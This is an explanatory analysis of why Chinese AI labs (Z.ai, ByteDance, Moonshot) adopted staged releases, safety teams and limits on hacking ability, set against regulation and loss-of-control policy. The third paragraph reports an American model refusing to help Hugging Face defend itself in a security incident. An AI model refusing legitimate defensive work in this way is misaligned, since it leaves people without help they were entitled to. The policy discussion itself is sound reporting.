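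In a staged release, a developer opens a model to users in steps and can watch for problems before going further. Z.ai might have chosen this because Xi had asked for better measures against loss of control, or because regulators were also raising the subject by September. It may also have followed the example of Anthropic, which had restricted access to its Mythos model earlier in the year because of the model's hacking ability. Chinese officials were reportedly considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models, including unreleased ones, though the laboratory leaders Graylin met said that nobody had pressed them to close their models. A company short of computing power may also stage a launch because it cannot serve everyone at once. The release date alone is not evidence for any one of these reasons over the others.

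ByteDance's cloud arm had promised in December 2024 to have a specialist safety team. The new department came 22 months later and could be a larger version of that team or a response to something else. ByteDance has more reason than most companies to prepare for regulators, since CAC once had its news app removed from app stores for three weeks. TC260's third framework, which covers agents and loss of control at length, had appeared a month before the department. A reorganisation of this size probably takes longer than a month to plan, so the framework is unlikely to have been the only cause.

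Moonshot's limits on Kimi may cost the company business, because the skills that help attackers also help defenders. Loke writes that Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to defend itself in a security incident involving OpenAI after an American model refused to help. The incident also made governments more nervous about what such models could do. Moonshot had particular reason to care about foreign opinion. Kimi K3 had fuelled an American debate about the dangers of open Chinese models, and Graylin found that a growing share of Chinese laboratories' revenue came from abroad.

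Beijing had its own concerns about exports. The Concordia AI brief on Moonshot's restrictions also covered new Chinese export controls on AI, which it described as "not the end of open weight". A model that was worse at hacking might be easier to defend to officials in both countries. That seems a likelier motive for the restrictions than Xi's general remarks about risk, which did not mention cyberattacks, though his speech would have made the decision easier to justify in China. AIIA's commitments probably had little to do with it, since Moonshot was not one of the seventeen original signatories or the five companies that joined in 2025.
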